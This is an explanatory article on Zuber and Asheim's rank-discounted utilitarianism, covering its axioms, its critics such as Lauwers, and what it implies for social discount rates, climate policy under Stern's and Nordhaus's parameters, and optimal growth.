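# Rank-discounted utilitarianism: Zuber and Asheim's case for social discounting

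## Discounting and equal treatment of generations before 2012

Rank-discounted utilitarianism is a rule in welfare economics for comparing possible futures in which some generations live better than others. It gives the most weight to the worst-off generation and progressively less to better-off ones, regardless of when they live. The economists Stéphane Zuber and Geir Asheim proposed it in *Justifying social discounting* (2011), which the *Journal of Economic Theory* published in 2012. The paper addresses an old dispute about how much the well-being of later people should count in decisions made now. Governments face that question whenever a policy has costs today and benefits decades later, as with cutting carbon emissions or storing nuclear waste.

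### The standard rule and the Ramsey formula

Economists usually describe the long run as a stream: a list of well-being or consumption levels, one for each generation, possibly without end. Write x_t for the consumption of generation t, and let the function u turn consumption into utility, a numerical measure of well-being. Time-discounted utilitarianism ranks streams by the sum

Σ β^(t−1) u(x_t) = u(x_1) + β u(x_2) + β² u(x_3) + …

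where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1. Every step into the future multiplies a generation's weight by β once more. The Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, whose *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) founded this branch of economics, illustrated the effect with a mild case, in which enjoyment now counts twice as much as the same enjoyment a century later. A discount of about 0.7 per cent a year is enough for that. Over a thousand years the weight halves ten times, so a person alive at the end of them counts for 1/1,024 of a person alive today.

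Discounting well-being is a different thing from discounting money or consumption, as Ramsey already warned. Someone who thinks all generations matter equally can still value an extra pound in 2100 below an extra pound now, simply because people in 2100 may be richer and get less out of it. The social discount rate covers both considerations. It is the yearly return at which giving up a little consumption now for the sake of a later generation leaves social welfare unchanged, and the Ramsey rule splits it into parts:

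social discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ, which equals −ln β, is the rate of pure time preference, the rate at which the weight on utility falls with time alone. The growth rate of consumption per head is g, and η (eta) measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. When someone's consumption goes up by 1 per cent, a further unit is worth about η per cent less to them. The value of an extra unit therefore falls at a rate of ηg a year as people get richer, and discounting for time adds δ to that rate. An investment must return at least δ + ηg a year to be worth the sacrifice.

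In a 1995 lecture, *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, the economist Kenneth Arrow took η as 1.5, growth as 1.2 per cent and δ as 1 per cent, which gives a social discount rate of 2.8 per cent. With δ at zero, the rate would be 1.8 per cent. Differences of that size matter a lot over long periods. By Arrow's figures, a benefit fifty years away keeps 61 per cent of its value at a rate of 1 per cent, 14 per cent at a rate of 4 per cent, and less than 1 per cent at a rate of 10 per cent, the official United States rate for two decades.

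Arrow thought the ηg term fairly uncontroversial. The dispute is over δ, and data alone can't settle it. The economist Charles Manski points out in *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) that the discount rate in climate models partly expresses a preference about equity between generations, and that researchers choose the rate themselves instead of asking the public.

### Against discounting well-being

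The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that the date of a person's life cannot change the value of that person's happiness. He allowed for uncertainty, including about whether later people will exist, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019). This exception is compatible with his principle, because a discount for the risk of extinction reflects the chance that some future happiness never occurs and does not reduce the value of that happiness if it does occur.

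The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou argued that people undervalue the future because their "telescopic faculty" is defective. According to Collard (1996), in *Pigou and Future Generations*, Pigou concluded that the present generation would invest too little, particularly in human capital. Ramsey wrote more bluntly that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Twenty years later, the Oxford economist Roy Harrod called pure time preference a "polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion".

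These remarks are closer to insults than arguments, but Arrow supplies the argument behind them. A moral judgement may treat people differently because of a relevant property, such as being richer, but living later isn't one. A disinterested spectator, who belongs to no generation, would have no reason to favour the early ones. Andreas Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, reports broad agreement among moral philosophers that δ should be zero, though he suspects that they have overlooked reasons we may have to favour people with whom we have particular relationships.

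Ramsey was not entirely consistent. He told a Cambridge discussion society that the world's eventual cooling was so far off that its present value at compound interest was almost nothing. Arrow reads the remark as a concession. SJ Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, suggest that Ramsey may have adopted the impartial view in his paper only to give the argument a coherent moral framework. The remark is weak evidence for either reading, because it comes from a talk to friends about seeing the universe in perspective.

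### Against treating all dates alike

Setting δ = 0 leads to trouble over how much a nation should save, and the first awkward figure came from Ramsey himself. He assumed that utility has a ceiling, which he called bliss, and derived a rule that the rate of saving times the marginal utility of consumption (the utility of one more pound spent) should equal the gap between bliss and present utility. John Maynard Keynes gave him a short proof. If a nation saving z pounds a year spends one pound more, it reaches every later level of utility 1/z of a year late, so it spends 1/z of a year less at bliss and 1/z of a year more at today's level. The loss is the gap divided by z, and the gain is the utility of one pound. These are equal at the best rate of saving, which gives Ramsey's rule.

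Ramsey applied his saving rule to a family with £500 a year. On his illustrative scale, bliss is 8, spending £200 gives a utility of 3, and an extra pound at that level adds about 1/60. Since 300 × 1/60 equals 5, the gap between bliss and the utility of spending £200, under the rule the family should save £300 and live on £200. He admitted that this was far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

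A thought experiment that Arrow takes from the economist Tjalling Koopmans shows why the figure is so high. Nothing keeps, so nobody can save, until a single investment opportunity appears that only the first generation can use. Each unit it gives up yields a small benefit to every later generation for ever. Without discounting, the endless series of gains outweighs any finite loss, so a larger sacrifice is always better than a smaller one, as long as it falls short of the first generation's entire income. Because this case could seem artificial, Arrow then gave every generation the same opportunity. He found that the best plan is to save a share of income equal to 1/η, whatever the return on capital. With η at 1.5, that share is two-thirds. Using a similar model with a 5 per cent return, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gets 98 per cent under the values that Nicholas Stern used for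 climate policy and 40 per cent under William Nordhaus's.

Such models are highly simplified, with output depending on capital alone and no technical progress. James Mirrlees allowed for technical progress in *Optimum Growth when Technology is Changing* (1967), and according to Zuber and Asheim, he still found that present generations should save up to half of their net income. This makes it hard to attribute the problem entirely to the models' simplicity.

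Keeping δ at zero and raising η to 3 would bring the saving rate in Arrow's model down to a third, but η also governs how we compare rich and poor people living now. Beard and Kaczmarek quote Stern and his co-author Taylor, who replied to Nordhaus that at η = 3, a transfer from a wealthy person to someone with a fifth of their resources would be worthwhile even if over 99 per cent of the money were lost on the way. The arithmetic is right, since an extra pound is worth 5³ = 125 times as much to the poorer person, but few people who want a higher discount rate also want to endorse such transfers.

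In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism may demand "heavy sacrifices of the poorer generations" for the benefit of far richer later ones. In a growing economy, the generations that save are poorer than those that inherit, yet saving still raises the sum of utilities as long as the rich gain more than the poor lose. Rawls granted that discounting would correct this to some degree, but he refused to endorse it. He wrote that treating people differently because of when they live has "no intrinsic ethical appeal" and, in a line quoted in the HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice*, that such devices "simply mitigate the consequences of mistaken principles". In his view, if adding up utilities gives the wrong answer about saving, the principle itself is wrong, and offsetting the error with a second unfairness doesn't correct it.

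Arrow weighed the same two intuitions but favoured discounting. He concluded that pure time preference must be positive because no generation should have to save two-thirds of its income, and he tentatively put it at about 1 per cent. According to Zuber and Asheim, most economists likewise accepted discounting as the lesser of two evils.

An observation of Ramsey's makes this compromise look less arbitrary. If the interest rate r is constant and above the rate of time discount δ, discounting the future gives the same plan as not discounting and raising marginal utility to the power r/(r − δ). In his words, we can "translate our discounting of the future into a discounting of high incomes". If interest is 4 per cent and δ is 1 per cent, the power is 4/3, so an η of 1.5 behaves like an η of 2, and the saving rate falls from two-thirds to a half.

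It can do so only while later people are richer. Ramsey found that when the time discount exceeds the interest rate, consumption sinks towards bare subsistence. The discount then works against the poor. Zuber and Asheim mention a similar result for economies that depend on an exhaustible resource. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected that even in a rich future some people will be badly off, and that it is wrong to discount their well-being because their contemporaries are doing well. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that those richer contemporaries should carry the main burden of helping them, which may be right but does not help the badly off if their contemporaries fail to do so.

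### What endless streams rule out

A separate difficulty arises when time has no end. Economists allow for this because a planner who picks a final year must still decide how much to leave behind in case the world goes on. But undiscounted sums over endless streams are often infinite, and then they cannot be used to rank the streams. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example due to the mathematician David Gale, in which a cake that never spoils has to feed infinitely many generations. Extra cake is worth less to those who already have plenty, so evening out any unequal division improves it. The only equal division gives everyone nothing, which is the worst plan, so no best plan exists.

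To find out whether another formula could respect all generations, economists stated the conditions it would have to satisfy. Strong Pareto requires that a stream be better if some generation gains and none loses. Under ordinary Anonymity, swapping the well-being of two generations leaves a stream equally good. Strong Anonymity extends this to any reordering, even one that moves infinitely many generations. Time-discounted utilitarianism satisfies Strong Pareto but fails even ordinary Anonymity, because moving a good life to a later date lowers the total.

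With finitely many generations, the plain sum of utilities passes all of these tests. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2021), in *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto*, review the impossibility results for infinitely many generations. Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no complete ranking can combine ordinary anonymity and Strong Pareto with continuity, the condition that tiny changes in every generation's well-being never cause a jump in the ranking. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed that no formula that gives each stream a single number, continuous or not, can satisfy both anonymity and Strong Pareto, even if every life is either good or bad, with nothing in between.

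In *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020) use the same technique to prove a related result. For each real number between 0 and 1, they build a pair of streams, one better than the other, so that any scoring function must leave a gap between the two scores. Anonymity and the Pareto condition together prevent the gaps from overlapping. Every gap contains a fraction, so a scoring function would require at least as many fractions as real numbers, but there are fewer fractions.

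Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking without scores can satisfy ordinary anonymity and Strong Pareto. His proof relies on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees that certain objects exist without giving a way to construct them. William Zame in 2007 and Luc Lauwers in 2010 showed that nobody can explicitly describe such a ranking, so a planner could know that one exists and have no way of finding out which of two policies it ranks higher.

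Strong Anonymity contradicts Strong Pareto outright. Suppose the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … is changed to 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … by raising the second generation from 0 to 1. Under Strong Pareto, the second stream is better. But both streams contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so each is a reordering of the other, and under Strong Anonymity they are equally good. Weakening Pareto so that it applies only when every generation gains doesn't remove the contradiction. Zuber and Asheim adapt an example in which one stream runs 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 4/5, … and the other runs 1/4, 1/3, 1/5, 2/3, 1/6, 3/4, …. Every generation is better off in the first stream, but the two contain the same numbers, so Strong Anonymity still makes them equally good.

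Anyone who wants Strong Anonymity must therefore give up part of Pareto, at least for some streams. Doing so would not answer Rawls's objection, because the plain sum over a finite list of generations treats all dates alike and can still require the poor to save heavily for the rich. A rule that considers only the worst-off generation avoids this, but if the first generation is the poorest, the rule never lets it save anything, however much its descendants would gain. This leaves open whether a rule can treat all dates equally and let a poor generation save something for its richer successors, without requiring it to save most of what it has.

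## The 2012 proposal: discounting by rank instead of by date

Zuber and Asheim keep the discount factor β but attach it to a generation's rank in well-being instead of its date. Sort the generations from worst off to best off, and write x[1] for the lowest level, x[2] for the next lowest, and so on. Rank-discounted utilitarianism scores the stream by

W = (1 − β) Σ β^(r−1) u(x[r]) = (1 − β) [u(x[1]) + β u(x[2]) + β² u(x[3]) + …]

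where r is the rank and β lies between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − β makes the weights add up to one, so a stream that gives every generation the same level c scores exactly u(c). With β = 0.9, the worst-off generation has a weight of 0.1, the second worst-off 0.09 and the third 0.081. Changing the dates makes no difference, because sorting undoes the change. If no generation is ever worse off than the one before it, rank and date coincide, and the formula ranks streams exactly as time-discounted utilitarianism does.

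Koopmans's thought experiment illustrates the effect of the weights. A poor first generation can make a sacrifice that slightly benefits every later generation for ever. Suppose the sacrifice is one unit, with u(x) = x and β = 0.9. The first generation has a weight of 0.1 and all its richer successors together have 0.9, so the sacrifice is worth making only if each successor gains more than 1/9 of a unit. With β = 0.5, each would have to gain more than one unit.

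Weights that depend on rank come from the measurement of inequality. The Gini social welfare function multiplies average income by one minus the Gini coefficient. For three people, this gives their incomes weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, from poorest to richest. John Weymark and Udo Ebert generalised the idea to other declining weights, and in 1990 Walter Bossert characterised a family of such measures, the single-series Ginis, which includes the weights β^(r−1). Bossert needed assumptions about how the score changes when every income doubles or rises by the same amount. Zuber and Asheim instead take their assumptions from the theory of choice over time.

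### Streams with no ascending order

Unlike finite lists, some infinite streams can't be sorted into ascending order. In (1, 0, 0, 0, …), the 1 would have to come after all the zeros, but any reordering puts it at some finite position, with more zeros after it.

Zuber and Asheim therefore extend the rule. Let ℓ be the lowest level that infinitely many generations either have or come arbitrarily close to (mathematicians call it the limit inferior). In (1, 0, 0, 0, …) it is 0, and in a stream that alternates between 3 and 7 it is 3. The extended score is

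W = u(ℓ) + (1 − β) Σ β^(r−1) (u(x[r]) − u(ℓ))

where the sum covers only the generations below ℓ. The score starts at u(ℓ) and falls for each generation that is worse off than that, most of all for the worst off. A generation above ℓ has infinitely many others below it, so its rank is in effect infinite and its weight is zero. The stream (1, 0, 0, 0, …) scores u(0), as if the first generation had nothing either.

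Strong Anonymity leads to this result. Moving the 1 in (1, 0, 0, 0, …) to place 101, behind a hundred zeros, gives a stream that is exactly as good under Strong Anonymity. Raising every generation after the 1 to the same level can't make things worse, and it gives a hundred zeros followed by endless ones. This stream is in ascending order, so the original formula applies. With β = 0.9 and u(x) = x, its value is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, which is an upper limit on the value of (1, 0, 0, 0, …). Moving the 1 further back brings this limit as close to zero as we like, so the original stream cannot be worth more than a stream of zeros.

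The zero weight matters most when the present is richer than the future. Compare (100, 1, 1, …) with (50, 2, 2, …), again with β = 0.9 and u(x) = x. Time discounting puts the first stream ahead by 10.9 to 6.8, although every generation after the first is twice as well off in the second. The extended rule puts the second ahead by 2 to 1. It satisfies Hammond Equity for the Future, which says that a sacrifice by the present that raises all later generations never makes a stream worse, provided that the present remains better off than they are. Time-discounted utilitarianism fails this condition. But the extended rule also places (2, 1.01, 1.01, …) above (100, 1, 1, …), so a rich first generation would have to give up 98 of its 100 units to raise every later generation by a hundredth of a unit.

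### The eight axioms

A stream is bounded if all its levels stay below some finite ceiling. Zuber and Asheim prove in Theorem 1 that a ranking of all bounded streams satisfies eight axioms exactly when it has the extended form, for some β between 0 and 1 and some continuous, increasing function u.

Four of the axioms are fairly mild. Order requires the ranking to compare any two streams consistently. Continuity again rules out jumps in the ranking. Under Monotonicity, a change that benefits some generations and harms none leaves the stream at least as good as before. Restricted Dominance adds minimal concern for the present by requiring that, if all generations have the same level, lowering the first generation's level makes the stream worse.

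Strong Anonymity is the fifth axiom. The remaining three come from the axioms Koopmans used in 1960 to characterise time-discounted utilitarianism. Koopmans imposed them on all streams, whereas Zuber and Asheim impose them only on non-decreasing ones. Under Restricted Separable Present, the trade-off between the first two generations does not depend on what later generations have. Under Restricted Separable Future, if the first generation has the same level in both streams, that level does not affect how the streams compare. Under Restricted Stationarity, adding the same generation to the front of both streams does not change their ranking, provided that generation is no better off than anyone already in them. Without the restriction to non-decreasing streams, these three axioms and the four mild ones would yield time-discounted utilitarianism, which Strong Anonymity rules out.

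The case for the restriction rests on an example. Lowering the first generation by one unit and raising the second by two turns the stream (2, 2, 5, 5, …) into (1, 4, 5, 5, …), and (2, 2, 2, 2, …) into (1, 4, 2, 2, …). If the trade-off between the first two generations never depended on the others, the change would have to be an improvement in both cases or in neither. Zuber and Asheim find it reasonable to accept the change when the others have 5 and reject it when they have 2. With 5, the second worst-off generation gains at the expense of the worst off, while with 2, the gain goes to the best-off generation. In *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden also single out Koopmans's unrestricted condition as particularly questionable ethically.

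With u(x) = x and β = 0.9, the scores come out as follows.

| Streams compared | Rank discounting | Time discounting |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 4, 5, 5, …) against (2, 2, 5, 5, …) | 4.51 to 4.43 | 4.51 to 4.43 |
| (1, 4, 2, 2, …) against (2, 2, 2, 2, …) | 1.9 to 2 | 2.08 to 2 |

In the second row, the generation with 4 has infinitely many others below it, so its gain has zero weight, and would even if the 4 were 4,000. This result depends on there being an infinite number of generations. With only seven, the 4 would have rank 7, and its gain of two units would count 0.9^6 × 2 = 1.06 times as much as one unit for the worst off, just enough to make the change an improvement. With eight, the change would no longer be an improvement. The intuition behind the example is plausible, but it supports giving the best-off generation less weight, rather than zero weight as the extended rule does.

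The proof first uses Strong Anonymity to sort the streams, so that only ranks matter. Restricted Separable Present makes trade-offs between the two lowest ranks independent of everyone higher. Restricted Separable Future and Restricted Stationarity let us add or remove generations at the bottom, so the same independence holds for ranks 2 and 3, ranks 3 and 4, and so on. These pairs overlap, so a theorem by the economist Terence Gorman implies that every group of ranks is independent of the rest. The score must then be a sum with one term for each rank, u₁(x[1]) + u₂(x[2]) + ….

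Adding a generation at the bottom moves the others up one rank without changing which of two streams is better. Each term must therefore equal the term below it multiplied by a fixed number, β, and β must be less than 1 for the infinite tail to have finite weight. Zuber and Asheim first prove this for streams that eventually level off, then use Continuity to extend it to every ascending stream. An argument like the one about the hundred zeros covers streams that cannot be put in ascending order.

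The theorem does not specify β or u, so two planners could accept all eight axioms and still disagree about how much a poor generation should save.

### Gains that count for nothing

Strong Anonymity contradicts Pareto, so the extended rule has to violate Pareto for some streams, and it does so for streams that can't be put in ascending order. Zuber and Asheim give the example of two streams beginning 1/3, 2/3 and 1/4, 1/3, in which every generation is better off in the first. Both contain levels that fall towards zero, so ℓ is zero in both, nobody is below it, and both score u(0).

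Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020) give a starker case in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being*, a working paper from the same line of research. In their example, the stream 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … is no better than a stream of zeros. The problem can also arise in ordinary streams. If every generation has 2, raising one to 3 adds nothing to the score, whereas lowering one to 1 reduces it by 0.1 when β = 0.9 and u(x) = x.

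Zuber and Asheim reply that the rule satisfies Strong Pareto wherever streams do have an ascending order. A gain counts in full as long as only finitely many generations remain below the one that receives it. They add that earlier attempts to combine any form of anonymity with a numerical score and some concern for the present had not produced attractive rules. One such rule, by Toyotaka Sakai, considers only the highest and lowest levels that a stream keeps approaching, so changes to a finite number of generations cannot affect the stream's score.

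The econometrician Luc Lauwers objected in a short reply from December 2011, *Strong anonymity and infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2011). He starts with the levels 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, …, which rise towards 1. Stream a places them at generations 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and gives every other generation a million. Stream b gives a million to generations 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a level below 1 to every other generation. The two streams contain the same levels, so under Strong Anonymity they are equally good. If the third generation in b then gains a hundredth of a unit, b becomes strictly better than a. Lauwers calls these verdicts "hard to defend", which seems right.

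Lauwers thinks the problem arises because reordering an endless stream of generations can change the share who are well off from almost none to almost all, whereas reordering a finite group never changes that share. Such shares make sense when the items come in a definite order, as generations do. For example, a weekly event is more frequent than a yearly one, although both happen infinitely many times. He would therefore allow only reorderings that preserve long-run shares.

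Lauwers also sketches an alternative, which scores a stream by the levels it keeps approaching, each weighted by its long-run share. If the same cycle of good and bad generations repeats forever, this alternative counts every level in the cycle, whereas the extended rule counts only the worst. But it cannot compare all streams, because some have no well-defined long-run shares. It also ignores any finite number of generations unless two streams tie, so it gives the present almost no protection. Lauwers accepts rank discounting for non-decreasing streams, where his objection does not arise.

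Asheim and colleagues later gave another defense of Strong Anonymity. Climate policy affects who will be born and how many people there will be, so there is no natural way to pair the people in one future with those in another. If we could pair them however we liked, the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … would be both better and worse than itself, since one reordering has the effect of raising a single 0 to 1 and another of lowering a single 1 to 0. They conclude that a place in the list does not identify a particular person, and that the order of the list should not matter.

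This is a good answer for lists of people, but a weaker one for the 2012 paper, which compares generations. A planner can match the fifth generation under one policy with the fifth under another, even if its members are different people. Asheim and colleagues concede part of this when they discuss an example by Luc Van Liedekerke and Lauwers with a hundred people in every generation. In one future, 99 people in each generation have a well-being of 1 and one has 0. In the other, one has 1 and 99 have 0. They grant that when the size of each generation is fixed, it may be hard to maintain that the two futures are equally good.

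### Choices that reverse over time

A second drawback is that a plan can stop being the best one merely because time has passed. With u(x) = x and β = 0.55, the stream (3, 2, 2, 5, 5, …) scores 2.64 and (3, 1, 4, 5, 5, …) scores 2.57, so the first ranks higher. Once the first generation, which had 3 units in both streams, has gone, the remaining streams (2, 2, 5, 5, …) and (1, 4, 5, 5, …) score 2.91 and 2.95, so the second now ranks higher.

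The order flips because the departed generation affected the others' ranks. The choice is whether one generation should drop from 2 to 1 so that the next can rise from 2 to 4. The loss has a weight of 0.45. While the generation with 3 is still in the ranking, the first unit gained has a weight of 0.25, but the second has a weight of only 0.14 because it lifts its recipient past 3 into a higher rank. The gains total 0.38, which is less than the loss. After the generation with 3 has left, both units have a weight of 0.25, and their total of 0.50 exceeds the loss.

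A planner could avoid the reversal by keeping past generations in the ranking. The present generation's obligations to later ones would then depend on how well past generations had lived, which many people would find odd.

Zuber and Asheim acknowledge the problem and trace it to their weakening of Koopmans's stationarity axiom. They say the reversal does not arise in the two standard growth models to which they apply the rule, but accept that it might elsewhere. They also note that it prevents economists from using recursive methods, which solve a long problem one period at a time and are especially useful under uncertainty.

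Asheim later developed a more ambitious reply, that equal treatment itself makes some inconsistency unavoidable. *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity* (Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra 2020) starts from the intuition that a stationary rule that is sensitive to the present must be less sensitive to later generations. Suppose a rule that adds up utilities gives the first generation a share w of the total weight. Under stationarity, the same rule applies from the second generation onwards, so that generation gets a share w of the remaining 1 − w. Its weight, w(1 − w), is less than w, and the weights keep shrinking with each generation. An earlier version of the paper was titled "The necessity of time inconsistency for intergenerational equity", and Asheim explicitly applied the argument to rank-discounted utilitarianism in a seminar in Marseille. If the argument is right, inconsistency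 counts against every impartial rule that is sensitive to the present, as long as planners apply the same rule afresh at each date. Inconsistency is then a poor reason to single out rank discounting, though it remains a problem for a government whose plans keep changing.

### How much sensitivity Strong Anonymity allows

No formula that keeps Strong Anonymity can reduce these failures of Pareto by ignoring fewer gains, if we also accept four further axioms. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2022) show this in *Maximal sensitivity under Strong Anonymity*, and the 2020 working paper sets out the argument. The first two axioms are Monotonicity and Continuity. The third, Very Weak Pigou–Dalton Transfer, requires that taking from a richer person to help a poorer one be acceptable at least when the rich person's loss is small enough compared with the poor person's gain. The fourth, Critical-Level Consistency,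 requires that if adding one person at some level of well-being is acceptable, adding infinitely many people at that level is acceptable too.

Under these axioms, a gain to one person can matter only if all but finitely many others are better off than that person by some fixed margin. Rank-discounted utilitarianism counts every such gain, so no rule that meets the axioms can count more. The rule that considers only the worst off also meets the axioms, but it counts far fewer gains, only those that go to someone worse off than everybody else.

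The transfer axiom explains why the badly off matter and the well off do not. Without it, a mirror-image rule that gives the most weight to the best off would satisfy all the other axioms. The result shows that gains are ignored largely because of Strong Anonymity rather than the 2012 formula, since anyone who keeps that axiom and wants to count more gains must give up one of the other four.

The second finding of the 2022 paper is that adding people to an infinite population can never make it better. The reasoning resembles David Hilbert's story of a full hotel with infinitely many rooms, which can still take a new guest if every guest moves along one room. Adding a person at the level ℓ leaves the stream equally good, and so does adding one above ℓ, because gains above ℓ don't count. Under rank discounting, adding a person below ℓ makes the stream worse. If everyone has 5, β is 0.9 and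 u(x) = x, a newcomer with 9 leaves the score at 5, and a newcomer with 3 lowers it to 4.8, even if a life at 3 is well worth living. This conflicts with the view that adding a worthwhile life is never bad, but only for populations that are already infinite. Rules for finite populations of different sizes need separate treatment.

Asheim and colleagues admit that this may be a "bitter pill to swallow", and that people who already doubt Strong Anonymity can take it as further evidence that the axiom is too strong. Others have kept Strong Pareto and weakened anonymity. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024), for instance, requires only that reordering two streams in the same way leave their comparison unchanged, and derives a utilitarian ranking. In *Exploring infinite population utilitarianism under strong anonymity*, Asheim, Kamaga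 and Zuber have since tried a utilitarian rule that keeps Strong Anonymity.

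## What the 2012 paper implies for discount rates, climate policy and growth

The eight axioms do not determine β or the utility function, and the discount rate depends on both. For applications, Zuber and Asheim mostly use the standard function u(x) = x^(1−η)/(1−η), or the logarithm of x when η is 1. A society must then choose β and η, which under the rank rule both express its aversion to inequality.

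### Two measures of inequality aversion

If a richer generation gives one unit to a poorer one and remains richer, the transfer raises the score even when η is zero and a unit is worth the same to everybody, because the poorer generation has a lower rank and therefore a larger weight. If η is above zero, the unit is also worth more to the recipient, who has less. Zuber and Asheim prove that one version of the rule is at least as inequality averse as another exactly when its β is no higher and its η no lower. The more averse version accepts every equalising transfer that the other accepts, including those in which part of the money is lost on the way.

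Rank weights can make up for a utility function that values a unit more for a richer generation than for a poorer one. With β = 0.9, equalising transfers never lower the score as long as a unit is always worth at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as much to the richer generation.

Under time discounting, δ measures how unequally the rule treats dates, and only η measures aversion to inequality. With η at zero, taking a unit from a poor later generation and giving it to a rich earlier one raises the discounted sum. Someone who cares about equity would therefore want a lower δ to be fair between dates, which lowers the discount rate, but also a higher η to be fair between rich and poor, which raises it in a growing economy. Rank discounting removes this conflict because its δ also measures aversion to inequality.

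### The rank-based discount rate

To find the social discount rate between generations 1 and t, let the first generation give up one small unit and invest it at a rate ρ per period. Generation t receives e^(ρ(t−1)) units. Write r₁ and r_t for the two ranks. The loss to welfare is proportional to β^(r₁−1) u′(x₁), where u′ is the value of an extra unit, and the gain is proportional to e^(ρ(t−1)) β^(r_t−1) u′(x_t). Setting them equal and taking logarithms gives

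ρ = [(r_t − r₁)/(t − 1)] δ + η × g

where g is the average growth rate of consumption between the two generations. The formula is exact for the standard utility function and approximate for others. If consumption always rises, ranks go up by one each period, the fraction equals 1, and the Ramsey rule returns. If generation t is poorer than the first, both terms are negative.

Under Proposition 9 of the 2012 paper, a more inequality-averse society has a discount rate at least as high as a less averse one if generation t is richer than the first, and no higher if generation t is poorer.

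Zuber and Asheim apply this to the two best-known positions on climate policy. Nordhaus, who favours gradual emission cuts, used δ = 1.5 per cent and η = 2. Stern, who called for strong immediate action, used δ = 0.1 per cent and η = 1. In the first scenario, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, with each year counted as a generation. In the second, it falls by 1 per cent a year for a few decades, then jumps permanently above its starting level. During the fall, each year ranks one place below the year before, so the fraction in the formula is −1. The table gives the discount rates and, in brackets, the present value of one unit of consumption fifty years away.

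| Parameters | 2% growth, either rule | 1% decline, time discounting | 1% decline, rank discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 5.5% (0.06) | −0.5% (1.28) | −3.5% (5.75) |
| Stern | 2.1% (0.35) | −0.9% (1.57) | −1.1% (1.73) |

If consumption never recovered, the first generation would have zero weight, and any sacrifice it made would count for nothing. Recovery also weakens the rank term for the generations that enjoy it. If consumption falls for ten periods, then rises above its starting level and keeps growing, the first generation has rank 10 and the eleventh has rank 11, so only a tenth of δ enters the per-period discount rate between them.

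### What this means for Stern and Nordhaus

Nordhaus's parameters are more inequality averse than Stern's, since both his δ and his η are higher. They support his gradual policy if consumption rises, but under the rank rule they imply far more protection of the future than Stern's do if consumption falls. The disagreement about climate policy then depends largely on whether later generations will be richer, which is at least partly a question of fact.

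Published carbon prices show how strong the effect is when the future is richer. In *Towards a representative social cost of carbon*, Dong, Tol and Wang (2024) computed the damage from one more tonne of carbon under several well-known pairs of parameters. They used ordinary time discounting, which matches rank discounting as long as consumption per head keeps rising.

| Source of the parameters | δ | η | Cost per tonne of carbon |
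|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | $48.8 |
| US budget office guidance, 2023 | 0.3% | 1.3 | $30.9 |
| Nordhaus, 2014 | 1.5% | 1.5 | $15.8 |
| Martin Weitzman, 2007 | 2% | 2 | $8.8 |

Each row has a higher δ and a higher η than the one above it. If we interpret these values as rank discounting, the rows run from the least to the most inequality averse, and the cost of carbon falls by more than four-fifths from the first row to the last. Nordhaus's earlier values, 3 per cent and 1, and his 2014 values cannot be ordered this way, because the earlier pair has a higher δ but a lower η. The earlier values happen to give a cost of $15.4, almost the same as the 2014 values.

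Zuber and Asheim call it a "provocative statement" that inequality aversion raises the discount rate, but it makes sense if later generations are richer than us, because cutting emissions is then a transfer from poor to rich. Later generations are richer in the central scenarios of most climate models, including those that Nordhaus and Stern used. Zuber and Asheim add that this may not hold for some poor countries that are especially exposed to climate change.

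Another problem with the formula is that its discount rate jumps when growth changes sign. With Nordhaus's δ, the rate is about 1.5 per cent if consumption rises by a tiny amount each year and about −1.5 per cent if it falls by a tiny amount. A benefit a hundred years away is worth 0.22 of a present unit in the first case and 4.5 units in the second, a twentyfold difference that results from an arbitrarily small change in the forecast. The score itself doesn't jump, but the rate at which it trades one generation's consumption for another's jumps whenever two generations swap ranks. Zuber and Asheim avoid the problem by stating their formula only for streams without ties. A government that expects near-stagnation could not do this, and time discounting would give it a stable discount rate.

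### When growth should stop

Discount rates value small changes to a given path. To find the best path, Zuber and Asheim turn to two standard growth models.

In the Ramsey model, each generation divides what it has between its own consumption and capital for the next. Net output f(k) rises with capital k, but the return on a further unit, f′(k), falls towards zero. If consumption is constant and the first generation gives up one unit to invest permanently, every later generation gains f′(k). As in Koopmans's thought experiment, the sacrifice is worthwhile if β f′(k) > 1 − β, or equivalently β(1 + f′(k)) > 1. Growth should therefore stop once β times the gross return, 1 + f′(k), is at most 1. In annual terms, this happens when the return on capital has fallen to about δ.

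If f(k) = √k and β = 0.9, growth stops when the return falls to 1/9, at a capital stock of 20.25 and consumption of 4.5. A society that starts with 4 units of capital could consume 2 forever, but under rank discounting it saves, and its consumption rises towards 4.5. A society that starts with 25 units consumes 5 forever, whereas under time discounting it would run down its capital and its consumption would fall towards 4.5. With β = 0.8, which means somewhat more aversion to inequality, the poorer society would stay at 2 rather than more than double its consumption. β alone determines where growth ends, and η affects only how fast the economy gets there.

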